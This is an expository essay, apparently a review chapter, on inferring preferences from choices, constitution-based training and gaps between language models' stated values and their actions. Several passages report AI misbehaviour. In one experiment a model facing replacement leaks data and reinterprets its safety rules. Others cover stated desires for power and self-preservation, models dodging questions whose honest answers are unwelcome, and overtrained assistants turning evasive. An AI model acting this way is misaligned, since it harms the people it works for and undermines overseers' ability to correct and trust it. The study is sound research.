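A choice is informative only in relation to the alternatives. If Ruth opens the page for an expensive phone, she may want it, or she may be checking what the cheaper one lacks. In *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out that clicks often reflect exploration or comparison, although recommender systems treat them as preferences. Their system reconstructs what else was on the page when a shopper clicked, has a language model propose several beliefs that could explain the click, and combines the results into a profile. These profiles matched or outperformed profiles built from interviews and questionnaires on tasks such as predicting shopping attitudes and personality.

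The system considers several explanations because a record can fit more than one equally well. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who always chooses doctors who take time to explain treatments, all of whom happen to be family doctors. An assistant could conclude that the patient wants explanations or wants family doctors, and its advice about a specialist who explains things well would depend on which it concluded.

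The benchmark gives a language model 5, 20 or 40 choices that a user made between two AI assistants, and deliberately pairs a moral value with a surface feature in each one. For instance, the user always prefers an assistant that avoids harm and uses formal language to one that promotes justice and uses informal language. The test question then swaps the surface features, so that the assistant that avoids harm is informal and the one that promotes justice is formal. The model has to predict which the user would choose.

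Nine models from Google, OpenAI and Meta followed the value only 30% of the time on average, and each scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Within families, larger models generally did slightly worse. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the rate to 25%, apparently because their reasoning often focused on the surface features.

The logistic model shows why this kind of record can't settle the question. Let a be the influence of the value and b the influence of the surface feature. In every example, the chosen option leads by one unit on both, so the examples show only that a + b is large. In the test question, the option with the preferred value leads by one unit on the value but trails by one on the feature, so the answer depends on a − b, which the examples don't constrain. More examples of the same kind can't help, and the rate was 31% with the fewest examples and 30%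 with the most. The benchmark therefore measures what models assume when the examples don't determine the answer.

A rate of 30% isn't necessarily a failure. Some people do choose an assistant for its manner, and Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that it is not always reasonable to predict that a user will follow the value. They also did not report how well people do on the same task. In a separate check, people who already knew which value a user preferred expected the user to pick the matching option 91% of the time, but they didn't have to work out the value from examples.

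In a more worrying follow-up, the prompt explicitly instructed the models to generalize the underlying value, but the rate rose only to 33%. The instruction removed the ambiguity about what to predict, so the remaining errors suggest that the models had trouble recognizing which value the choices had in common. When the prompt named the values, the models matched them to the options accurately. The newest model in the study was GPT-4.1, from April 2025, and current models may well do better.

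An assistant can solve this by finding or asking for a choice that separates the explanations. If every app Ruth has refused both requested her location and showed advertisements, her decision about an app that requests her location but shows no advertisements would be more informative than twenty more refusals of apps that do both. Her interview could also help, because her statement about privacy makes location the more likely reason for her refusals.

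### How often people repeat a choice

All these methods treat a recorded choice as evidence of a lasting preference. Some participants in the experiment with human victims changed their choice in the second round, but the first round had given them a reason to. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) repeated choices when nothing had changed in between.

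The researchers gave Americans pairs of invented life stories, each several paragraphs long, and asked, "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" The stories covered a person's work, family, friendships, income and death. Within each story, the researchers randomly varied the income, the age at death and other details, such as whether the person had a hard time at work. The main analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 people, weighted to resemble the adult population.

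About 2,000 people saw one pair again four weeks later, and they picked the same life 74% of the time. The researchers explain this with a simple model in which people follow their true preference most of the time and otherwise choose at random. If 30% of choices were random, half of those would match the true preference by chance, so about 85% of all choices would match it. Two choices agree when both match the true preference or neither does, which would happen about 74% of the time (0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745).

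If that is correct, about one in seven entries in a record of such choices doesn't match the person's true preference. Asking three times and taking the majority would give the true preference about 94% of the time, provided the errors are independent. But with only two answers per person, we can't tell whether the second was an error or a change of mind. If it was a change of mind, the newer choice deserves more weight. Choices between whole lives are also unusually complicated, so people may be more consistent in simpler ones.

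### The same choices put to GPT-5.4

Abdel Haq and colleagues gave the same pairs of stories to GPT-5.4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and told it to answer as an adult American. They did this before publishing the human results, so the model could not have learned them in training. The table shows how often different predictors match a single choice by a random person. The two estimates follow from the researchers' model of random choices.

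| Prediction | Choices matched |
|---|---|
| Another person's choice | 61% |
| GPT-5.4, answering directly | 66% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning first | 68% |
| The majority's true preference (estimate) | 71% |
| The same person's choice four weeks later | 74% |
| The person's own true preference (estimate) | 85% |

GPT-5.4 predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did, partly because its answers were more consistent than people's. Another reason seems to be that it usually identified the majority's preference. The researchers estimate that it did so in 86% of pairs when answering directly and 92% when reasoning first.

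No method that gives everyone the same answer could do much better than 71%. The remaining 14 points, up to 85%, depend on knowing the individual. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 each person's age, sex, marital status and number of children, then added their answers to eight questions about attitudes to money, work, risk, long life and similar subjects. Its predictions did not meaningfully improve in either case. The questions covered the same things that vary in the stories, but in general terms. A person's other choices between life stories might have helped more, because they involve the same trade-offs.

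The last row of the table also changes what counts as a good result. People's own repeated answers are a useful benchmark but not a strict upper limit, because they contain errors. A model that accurately inferred someone's settled preferences could match their recorded choices more often than their own repeated answers do.

To compare trade-offs, the researchers divided each detail's estimated effect on the choices by the effect of income, which gives the value of a longer life or an easier job in money. The published estimates imply that GPT-5.4, answering directly, valued a longer life about 45% more than people did and avoiding hardship at work about 31% less, though these differences could be due to chance. When it reasoned first, it valued them about 127% and 75% more than people did, and the difference for longer life was too large to be chance. Reasoning made the model slightly better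 at predicting which life people would choose but worse at estimating how much income they would give up for a longer life or an easier job. A developer who checked only the share of correct predictions would have picked the version with the less accurate trade-offs.

### The case against trusting behaviour by default

Economists have traditionally preferred evidence from behaviour to evidence from surveys. Abdel Haq and colleagues argue that behaviour is not automatically better evidence. Their main example is the value people place on staying alive, which researchers often estimate from the extra pay in dangerous jobs. If workers accept a slightly higher risk of death for a certain sum, that sum seems to be the price they put on the risk.

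One objection is that dangerous jobs differ from safe ones in other ways, such as noise, hours or location, and the extra pay may compensate for those. The people who take such jobs may also care less about risk than most. The calculation also assumes that workers can judge very small changes in the risk of death, but people do this badly. Lapses in self-control and attention add further errors. Someone who believes that life is priceless may still forget to fasten a seat belt, and an observer who saw only that behaviour would conclude that this person hardly values life.

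These objections also apply to assistants. A record of Ruth's settings comes from whatever apps she happened to install, and their prices and features vary together. She also may not have been paying attention when she chose some of the settings. Researchers can separate the factors that vary together by designing choices that change one thing at a time, as the life stories do.

Designed choices also have a weakness, because nobody in the study had to live the life they picked. By the stricter definition, these choices are stated preferences, so GPT-5.4 matched what people say they would choose. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that how people write about their lives may sometimes be more informative than how they behave, because temptation and inattention affect behaviour. Their experiment doesn't test this, since it has no record of the participants' real decisions about work, money or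 health. They also acknowledge that a model could have learned people's biases along with their preferences. They propose testing models on problems where the best decision is known and people reliably get it wrong, which would show whether a model makes the best decision or the common mistake.

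## Training a model on written principles

A record of choices can show what one person wants, but a developer training a model for millions of people also has to decide how the model should treat all of them. Some developers write down principles and train the model to follow them. Most principles express abstract values such as honesty, while the model has to choose between particular answers. When two principles conflict and the text gives no guidance, whichever model applies them decides how to trade them off. More detailed rules, reasons and examples leave less for that model to decide, but a few contrary examples in training can affect behavior more than a great deal of text.

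### How a principle becomes a reward

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, introduced the method. Until then, developers had usually trained assistants on tens of thousands of human judgements about which of two answers was better. The researchers replaced the judgements about harm with a constitution, a list of 16 principles that anyone could read. They chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way for research.

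Training had two stages. In the first, a model answered prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, criticized each answer in the light of a randomly drawn principle, and rewrote it. The researchers then trained a model on the rewritten answers. The second stage turned the principles into a reward:

1. The assistant gives two answers to the same prompt.
2. A judging model reads the prompt, both answers and one randomly drawn principle. One of the 16 asked for the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".
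3. The judging model assigns each answer a probability of being the better one. If it gives one answer 0.8, the training data record an 80% preference for it, not an outright win.
4. The researchers train a reward model on these judgements, so that it can score any answer.
5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant until it produces answers with higher scores.

The principles affect the finished assistant's behaviour only through the judging model's decisions, which the reward model has learned to imitate. The assistant doesn't look up the principles when it replies.

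The reward model learned from 182,831 comparisons of harm by the judging model, but its 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness still came from people. The balance between helpfulness and harmlessness therefore depended partly on the mixture of data, which none of the principles covered. Crowdworkers rated the resulting assistants as less harmful than assistants trained on human judgements of harm. However, assistants given too much training became harsh or added stock reassurances to most of their replies to harmful prompts. Rewriting some of the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

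### Honesty and kindness

Suppose Ruth shows an assistant the speech she will give at her sister's wedding tomorrow and asks whether it is good. The speech is far too long. In answer A, the assistant tells her so and suggests cuts. In answer B, it praises the speech's warmth and wishes her luck. One principle in the constitution is to choose the more honest response, and another is to choose the kinder one, but the constitution has no rule for cases where the two principles lead to different answers.

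Say the judging model gives answer A a probability of 0.9 when it sees the honesty principle and 0.2 when it sees the kindness principle. Each principle comes up about half the time, so over many similar comparisons the reward model learns the average, 0.55. It uses the same logistic formula as the model of Ruth's own choices, which implies:

score of A − score of B = ln(P / (1 − P))

Here P is the average probability for answer A, so A leads by ln(0.55 / 0.45), or 0.20. The table compares this judging model with two others given the same principles.

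| Judging model | A under honesty | A under kindness | Average | Lead of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats praise as kind | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Thinks it kind to spare Ruth a bored audience | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| Tolerates white lies | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.40 | −0.41 |

With the third judging model, reinforcement learning would push the assistant towards praising bad speeches, though nobody chose that behaviour or wrote it down. The judging model's idea of kindness and its tolerance for white lies come mostly from its own training, but developers can influence them with examples. Bai and colleagues, for instance, put several worked comparisons in the judging model's prompt, so constitutional training has used concrete cases from the start.

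The results also depend on which principles are on the list. If a developer adds a second honesty principle that largely repeats the first, the first judging model's average rises from 0.55 to 0.67 and A's lead rises from 0.20 to 0.69. A developer who only wanted to make the wording clearer could more than triple the lead without meaning to.

A rule that honesty comes first would settle this case, but as Ruth's ranking of privacy over convenience showed, a ranking doesn't establish how much more one value matters than another. The assistant wouldn't know from the rule whether to point out a trivial slip in the speech if that would upset her an hour before the wedding. It can often reduce the conflict by finding a third answer, such as praising the opening and suggesting one cut, but it still has to decide how much criticism to include.

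### One broad principle or many specific ones

Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, tested how specific principles need to be. They wrote four principles against each of five traits: a stated desire for power, a stated desire for self-preservation, a stated desire for self-replication, a tendency to take risks, and insistence on having an identity. They also wrote nine versions of the broad principle that the AI should do what is best for humanity. A judging model applied each set of principles to the same pairs of answers, and the researchers trained one reward model on each set of judgements, so only the principles differed.

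Nine tests of these and closely related traits checked whether the reward model scored a harmless answer above a risky one. On average, it did slightly better with the specific principles than with the broad ones. With the broad principles, it did worst on claims to an identity, preferring the harmless answer nearly 60% of the time. Kundu and colleagues suggest that such claims are less closely connected to the good of humanity.

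The broad principles did better than the specific ones on two more general tests. One test used 500 pairs of answers for which four crowdworkers had agreed which was less harmful, and the other used 438 pairs covering helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. With a wider range of training questions, the broad principles produced a reward model that detected harmful answers better than one trained on human judgements of harm. This pattern fits the principle of compatibility.

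Kundu and colleagues also trained assistants with the broad principles. An assistant trained on equal numbers of judgements based on these principles and human comparisons of helpfulness was nearly as helpful and harmless as one trained on a standard constitution, and it expressed much less desire for power or survival. Without the helpfulness comparisons, the assistant became evasive. The developers therefore had to use other data for the helpfulness side of the trade-off, even though the phrase "best for humanity" might seem to include being useful.

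In most of these tests one answer was plainly the harmless one, so they show that a model can recognize bad behaviour from a vague instruction, but not how it would weigh two good things against each other. Kundu and colleagues call it a "potentially huge problem" that the interpretation of the principle is left to the AI. They expect that interpretation to depend on culture, language and era, and ultimately on the text the model learned from. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal analysis of the experiment, adds that the resulting bias may be hard to notice before release, and concludes that specific principles give developers better control over the behaviour they target.

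Adding more principles, as opposed to making them more specific, seems to help only up to a point. Bai and colleagues found that the number of principles had no significant effect on how harmless the rewritten answers were, though they expected a longer list to make the answers more varied. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) inferred principles from people's choices between answers, then used them to predict the choices. Accuracy improved only marginally beyond 20 to 30 principles.

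### Asking the public

Developers wrote the constitutions above themselves. Three later projects sought public input, at different levels of detail. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) collected general statements from 1,002 US adults. Klingefjord and colleagues asked 500 Americans about particular situations. OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide about its models' behaviour (*Collective alignment*, 2025).

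| Project | Question to the public | Contribution to the target | Measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Do you agree with this general statement about how an AI should behave? | 95 widely supported ideas, reworded as principles | Ability, social bias, political opinions, raters' preferences |
| Klingefjord and colleagues | What should an assistant attend to when it answers this prompt, and which of two values is wiser here? | A graph linking values to situations, not yet used in training | Whether participants felt represented and thought the result fair |
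| OpenAI | How should our models behave? | Changes to its written specification | Agreement between people's views and the specification |

Participants in the first project could propose statements as well as vote on them. After removing duplicates and unusable entries, Huang and colleagues had 275 statements. A computer program sorted voters into two groups with different opinions, and the researchers scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' estimated rates of agreement. Multiplying the rates keeps a large group from outvoting a small one. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed with a statement, it scored 0.72, just below the effective threshold for inclusion of 0.723. The researchers then merged similar statements and reworded each one as an instruction to choose between responses. They merged statements so that repetition wouldn't give any idea extra weight; in Anthropic's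 own constitution, which they used for comparison, the word "harmless" appears six times.

People voted on each statement separately, so Ruth could have supported both honesty and kindness without considering what to do when they conflict. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they included the principles independently and left trade-offs "up to the model". They say these trade-offs will need much more human input in practice.

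They trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested and did equally well at mathematics and language. Human raters found the two models about equally helpful and harmless. None of the tests directly measured whether the model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had still not investigated how closely such a model follows any specific principle.

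One of the public's principles, that responses should be as unbiased and objective as possible, left a lot to interpretation. The public's model explained at length why the moon landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. But on political questions, the public's model declined to give an opinion more often. Huang and colleagues consider both behaviours consistent with objectivity. They may be right, but the people who voted for the principle never said whether they wanted the model to withhold political opinions.

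Klingefjord and colleagues tried to tie values more closely to specific decisions. Their method, moral graph elicitation, starts with a prompt, such as a parent asking how to handle disobedient children or a Christian girl asking for advice about an abortion. A chatbot asks each participant what they would pay attention to when choosing a response, then records their answers on a "values card", leaving out anything that is only a means to an end. Honesty can produce at least three different cards, about matching claims to the evidence, avoiding misunderstanding, or speaking in a way that feels true to oneself. Two people who both say they value honesty might therefore want quite different answers about Ruth's speech.

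Participants then judge which of two cards is wiser in a given situation. A card counts as wiser if someone who learned to choose by it would no longer need the other, for example because it already balances the other's concern against something else. These judgements, each tied to a situation, form a graph. A card on when to put honesty before tact could outrank both honesty and tact for questions about a friend's work, and another card could rank highest for medical questions.

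About 89% of participants felt well represented, and a similar share thought the final graph was fair even if their own value wasn't voted the wisest. These figures measure satisfaction with the process. Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model for later work, so the study doesn't show whether a graph produces better decisions than a list. A card also describes what to pay attention to, but not how to weigh it. For example, it may direct the assistant's attention to how Ruth could misinterpret its words without specifying how much disappointment a better speech is worth.

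In February 2025, OpenAI described pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. In a larger survey that August, it compared people's views with its Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave. People largely agreed with the document, and OpenAI revised it in response to some of the disagreements. People's reactions to a model's behaviour can reveal trade-offs that a vote on "honesty" would hide. But OpenAI revised a general text, so a trade-off would affect the model only if the new wording expressed it.

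### What reactions to answers leave out

Asking people about particular answers can miss concerns such as safety, because people comment on what they see, and assistants that developers have already trained to be safe rarely produce anything dangerous. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) compared the reasons people gave for preferring one answer to another with general statements that other people had written about how AI should behave. Words related to fairness appeared in 11.5% of the general statements and 0.7% of the reasons, and words related to safety appeared in 10.7% and 2.5%. The reasons mentioned directness more often than the general statements did.

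The researchers then built two constitutions of ten principles each. A language model inferred one entirely from people's choices between answers. The other took half its principles from people's reasons for such choices and half from general statements. Of 51 people who saw both, 41 preferred the mixed constitution for their own use. Everyone who gave safety, ethics or fairness as a reason for their preference chose the mixed constitution.

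When another 50 people rated single principles without seeing the full lists, the preference disappeared. Bell and colleagues conclude that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts. A simpler explanation that may also contribute is that people approve of almost any well-meaning principle when nothing competes with it, and notice what is missing only when they compare whole lists. Average agreement was about 4.5 out of 5 for principles from both lists.

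The constitutions also affected behaviour. Bell and colleagues trained a small model on each and gave both models 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. They labelled 11% of the answers from the mixed constitution's model as containing harmful or violent suggestions, compared with 37% from the other model. The researchers did the labelling themselves, and the two constitutions differed in how the principles were written as well as where they came from. Even so, the result is a good reason not to rely entirely on reactions to ordinary answers.

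### Current specifications and their gaps

The documents that developers use now contain much more than a list of values. Forethought, a research organization, defines a model specification in *How important is the model spec if alignment fails?* as a set of rules, default behaviours and guidance on trade-offs between high-level objectives. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution both combine objectives, prohibitions, rules and strategies for resolving conflicts, and describe traits such as curiosity and care. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec*, from March 2026, stresses "explicit, legible rules" alongside background values, while Anthropic relies more on explaining its reasons so that the model can use its own judgement.

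These parts deal with conflicts in different ways. A prohibition rules out some answers regardless of their benefit, which avoids a trade-off but doesn't apply to Ruth's speech. A priority determines which instruction outweighs the other, though not always by how much. A worked case shows the result of weighing the two values in at least one situation, such as an answer that mentions the speech's length but not its weaker jokes.

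*Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) looks for gaps in a specification by turning each principle into a rule with four parts: the principle's label, its level of authority, the conditions under which it applies, and what the model must then do. Two rules conflict if their conditions can both hold and no answer satisfies both requirements. If one rule has more authority, it can take precedence. If they have equal authority, the model has to rely on the specification's examples, definitions and guidance on trade-offs.

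*Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) looked for such gaps on a large scale. The researchers generated over 300,000 requests that each forced a choice between values that specifications endorse, and gave them to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. They measured how much the models' answers differed and checked answers against a specification. They found thousands of cases where the specification contradicted itself or allowed more than one interpretation. In other cases, it was too coarse to distinguish a better answer from a worse one.

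Zhang and colleagues report that requests which divided the models most had 5 to 13 times the usual rate of violations. This link makes disagreement more useful to a developer, who can find doubtful passages by looking for requests on which models disagree. Without the link, disagreement would be weak evidence of a gap, because the companies train their models on different documents and data. The requests were designed to be difficult, however, so these figures don't show how often ordinary users run into a conflict.

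Models from different companies also favoured different values, as in the wedding example, where each judging model fills the gap differently. Chan argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that developers who publish a specification should also report how closely their models follow it. Such reports would be most informative about conflicts like these, where a reader can't predict the model's behaviour from the document.

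### Experiments that vary the detail

Companies have mostly relied on argument to choose between giving models rules and giving them reasons. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) compared the two directly, using three specifications with the same five core rules. The first contained only the rules, the second also explained the reasons for each rule, and the third divided each rule into many subrules. The second and third were equally long. The researchers trained models on invented documents discussing a specification, then on examples of the desired behaviour.

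In the tests, the model worked as a company's email agent and discovered that it might be replaced. It could do something harmful to prevent this, such as leaking confidential data. Both longer specifications reduced harmful behaviour compared with the rules alone. Models with only the rules sometimes reinterpreted their own safety policies to justify causing harm. The table shows how often this happened.

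| Specification | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

On this measure, giving reasons helped more than adding detail. But the tests pushed the model toward behavior that a good specification should simply prohibit. Ruth's question involves two legitimate values, honesty and kindness, and reasons might be less decisive there because there are good reasons for both.

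Li and colleagues also showed that a text can determine what a model learns from ambiguous choices. They trained two models on the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, after first training each on a different specification. One specification explained the preferences by affordability, and the other by a liking for American things. The first model then preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics. As in the Deep Value Benchmark, the choices alone were consistent with both explanations.

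Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that this influence is fragile. Their models acted as dispatchers who choose a ship for a trading run. The researchers trained one model on documents totalling 190 million tokens to follow a seven-clause charter, even at the expense of profit. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. This fell to 13% when the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit over the charter. In conversation, the model endorsed the charter about as much as before.

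The 164 examples also made the model choose the charter's option much less often as that option became more expensive. Without them, the model kept choosing it as the price rose. A few concrete choices had introduced a trade-off that overrode the charter's text, and a user would not have discovered this by asking the model about its principles.

Baines and colleagues also tested whether a model would follow clauses that it had read about but not practised. They trained models on examples that demonstrated five of the seven clauses. Compliance with the other two rose from 19% to 53% in one model, and from 26% to 37% in another, when the model had also read the charter documents. The gain was smaller when the documents described these two clauses but gave no examples of a dispatcher following them.

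The two studies agree that text and demonstrations work best together. Li and colleagues didn't include demonstrations that contradicted the specification, which may be why their results look more encouraging. Baines and colleagues caution that AI companies may use better methods than the public ones they tested. But any company that trains on millions of judgements probably has some that conflict with its written principles, and in Baines and colleagues' tests, a 2% share of conflicting judgements was enough to affect the results.

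### General principles or cases

The main argument for general principles is that they apply to situations nobody foresaw. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* argues that a constitution favouring judgement over rules should, in theory, cope better with new circumstances. The success of "best for humanity" on tests it wasn't written for supports this. The reply is that such a principle applies broadly only because of how the model interprets it. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that a vague instruction such as "be wise" could work, because a model may know a lot about wisdom. But they object that nobody could then tell which values the model was using, or ensure they were the best available rather than the average of its training data.

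People also agree more easily on general principles. The typical statement in the public vote had a clear majority on one side. But people can agree on a word and want different things, as the three kinds of honesty show. They may also mean a principle as a rough generalization with exceptions, and a model could apply it too strictly. If half of the voters would tell Ruth the truth about her speech and half would not, the developer can't use a unanimous vote for honesty to decide which answer to prefer.

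Cases make such disagreements visible, because anyone who reads a case about Ruth's speech can see what the assistant gave up, and object. But cases cover only what their writers thought of or what users happened to ask, which is how fairness and safety almost disappeared from the reasons that Bell and colleagues studied. A decision also doesn't show why it was made. In one example from Bell and colleagues, a user writes nonsense words and someone prefers the longer of two polite replies. A model could infer that people like detail, but the person chose it because the shorter reply sounded dismissive.

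Recording the reason along with the decision helps with the second weakness. A set of related cases that differ in one detail at a time would help further. People could say what the assistant should tell Ruth if the wedding is in a month, a day or an hour, and if the speech is slightly too long or three times too long. Where they switch from candour to encouragement would show how much honesty they would give up for kindness. The developer could then check whether the judging model switches at the same points, and add a case or reword a principle where it doesn't.

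## What language models say they value and what they choose

Developers who train a model on principles need to know whether the training worked. The easiest check is to ask the model about its values, but a model can give the right answer when nothing is at stake and drop the value when acting on it has a downside. Suppose an assistant says that honesty should come before kindness, then praises Ruth's overlong speech. It would still pass an honesty test made of general questions. Similarly, the dispatcher models that Baines and colleagues trained kept endorsing their charter in conversation after they had largely stopped following it.

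Researchers have reported large gaps between the values models state and the choices they make. Each gap is partly real and partly a result of how researchers ask the questions and score the answers.

### Endorsing a value and choosing an action

In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) tested seven models on 56 values in each of 132 contexts, which paired 12 countries with 11 topics such as work, religion and health. The models first rated how far they agreed with each value. In a separate prompt, they chose between two actions, one written to express the value and one to reject it. The researchers averaged each model's answers over eight wordings of each task.

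Each model's answers in the two tasks differed in only 14% to 19% of cases. The headline scores are still low because Shen and colleagues calculated them only for "disagree", the rarer answer. They used a measure called F1, which here is the share of all "disagree" answers, in both tasks together, that have a matching "disagree" in the other task. These scores range from about 0.18 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is perfect, and several models scored lower for African and Asian countries than for North America and Europe. The published counts imply F1 scores for "agree" of about 0.89 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 0.91 for GPT-4o-mini.

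Those higher scores overstate consistency, since a model that agrees with nearly everything will often match itself by default. The counts also imply that when GPT-3.5-turbo said it disagreed with a value, it chose the action rejecting that value only about one time in ten. GPT-4o-mini did so about half the time. In 903 of Claude Sonnet 4's 1,106 mismatches, the model erred in the other direction, endorsing a value and then choosing the action that rejected it.

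Some of these mismatches are questionable. In one example, a model endorses loyalty, then chooses to publicly criticize members of its religious group when it disagrees with them, "rather than showing unwavering support". Someone can value loyalty and still reject unwavering support. Annotators from the relevant cultures judged only 88% of a sample of the actions correct, and a badly written action can produce a mismatch by itself. Both actions concern the same value, so the choice doesn't test how much of another value the model would give up for it.

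### General principles and particular cases

*Alignment Revisited* compares models' answers to 23 general questions with their choices in specific versions of the same problems. For example, GPT-4.1 said it was acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and it chose to swerve a car into one pedestrian to save five, but it chose not to swerve when doing so would kill two people. On average, the probability of following a principle differed between the general question and the specific cases by 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The paper left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because the model gave neutral answers to about 84% of the general questions.

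The car example counts as a deviation, but the general question mentioned only one death. GPT-4.1 may have been willing to trade one life for five but not two. If so, the two answers are compatible, and the second shows how large a trade-off the model would accept.

In another example, GPT-4.1 chose a partner as "Peter" and preferred the more attractive woman to the one with the higher income. As "Kate", with the same looks and salary, it preferred the man with the higher income. It explained this by compatibility and never mentioned gender, the only thing that had changed. This is a clearer fault, but it isn't a gap between a stated value and a choice, because the general question was whether people put attractiveness before financial success, and an answer to that is a belief about people, not a value.

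*AI Revealed Preferences* further objects that a model told it is controlling a car has no reason to think it really is. In the paper's own experiments, 20 models had to carry out the task they picked. When they could choose which of two questions to answer, they tended to avoid those where an honest answer would be unwelcome. The size of the effect implies that a model would pick such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. Avoiding a question isn't dishonest, but a developer would be unlikely to discover this tendency by asking the models whether they valued honesty.

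### Reasoning before answering

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) tested whether models contradict their stated values less when they reason before replying. It used 4,941 requests for advice about everyday and social dilemmas. For each request, a model stated whether its advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of ten broad values, such as security, achievement and tradition. The model then wrote one reply immediately and, separately, another after four steps of written reasoning. A second language model identified the values in each reply.

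The researchers ran GPT-4o on all the requests and compared four models on 500 of them. Each score below is the F1 averaged over the three possible answers, so it doesn't depend on one rare answer.

| Model | Immediate reply | Reasoning first | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 | 0.303 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 | 0.307 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.442 | 0.399 | 0.302 |

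Reasoning made three of the models less consistent with their stated values and one slightly more consistent. Rakshit and colleagues call this pseudo-deliberation, reasoning that looks principled but doesn't bring the answer into line with the model's values. For instance, GPT-4o's reasoning often mentioned power or achievement, but its reply left them out. Leaving them out isn't always a failure, since good deliberation includes considering something and deciding that it doesn't matter.

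The questions and replies concerned the same situation, so this gap can't be explained by comparing a general question with a specific choice. But a reply of ordinary length can't express every value a model has endorsed, and the scoring treats unmentioned values as neutral. GPT-4o's immediate replies differed from its stated values by a total of about 3.4 steps across the ten values, where moving from "encourage" to "neutral" is one step. Leaving out three or four endorsed values would be enough to produce that difference. The model that labelled the replies also agreed less with human annotators than they did with each other.

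These problems affect immediate and reasoned replies alike, so they explain the low scores better than the drop after reasoning. The drop may not apply to stronger models, since Gemini 3 Flash improved and two of the three models that got worse are small. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, found a similar split on a related question. They had models choose between pairs of drugs, policies or software described by four attributes, then name the attribute that mattered most. A logistic formula like the one fitted to Ruth's choices predicted 80% of new choices, but models named the formula's most influential attribute only 61% of the time. With reasoning turned on, the match improved for GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-14B on all three subjects. It fell for Ministral-3-14B, where turning on reasoning meant switching to a different version of the model.

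Revising the reply worked better than revising the reasoning. Rakshit and colleagues had a set of models compare GPT-4o's immediate replies with its stated values and rewrite the replies up to twice, which raised its score from 0.451 to 0.577. Revising the reasoning raised it only from 0.432 to 0.444. The same automated labelling guided the rewriting and scored the result, which favours the method, but human raters also preferred the rewritten replies in about two-thirds of comparisons, excluding ties.

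### Changing the answers on offer

Mahajan and colleagues asked how much of the gap depends on the options a model is given. They used 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy, care and creativity, and ranked them twice for each of 24 models.

For the stated ranking, a model compared every pair of values in general terms, in both orders and with five wordings, for a total of 1,200 questions. Values that won more often ranked higher. For the revealed ranking, the model chose between two actions in each of 3,000 dilemmas, such as whether an AI system should lie to help a sick child. A language model had already listed the values that support each action. Each choice counted as a win for the values behind the chosen action and a loss for those behind the other. The researchers converted these results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

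They compared the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on order. If d is the difference between a value's two ranks and n is the number of values, then without ties:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose a model's stated ranking is truthfulness, privacy, care and creativity, but its choices put privacy ahead of truthfulness and leave the other two in place. Two values each differ by one place, so the sum of d² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. Identical rankings give 1, exactly reversed ones give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0. With 16 values, two random rankings correlate above 0.5 or below −0.5 about one time in twenty, so the correlation for a single model is imprecise.

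The researchers then gave models either two options, which forced them to pick a side, or four, which also let them answer that the two sides were equal or that it depended on the situation. The researchers left those neutral answers out of the rankings.

| General questions | Dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Two options | Two options | Varied widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama-3.1-405B |
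| Four options | Two options | Much higher overall; about 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| Four options | Four options | Near zero or negative for many models |

Neutral answers to the general questions raised the correlation because they removed weak preferences. Suppose a model strongly prefers privacy to creativity but has no clear preference between privacy and justice. If forced to choose, it may pick justice every time because the word sounds weightier, and those answers count as much as its strong preference. With four options, it can decline to rank privacy and justice. Models gave neutral answers to between 48% and 100% of the general questions.

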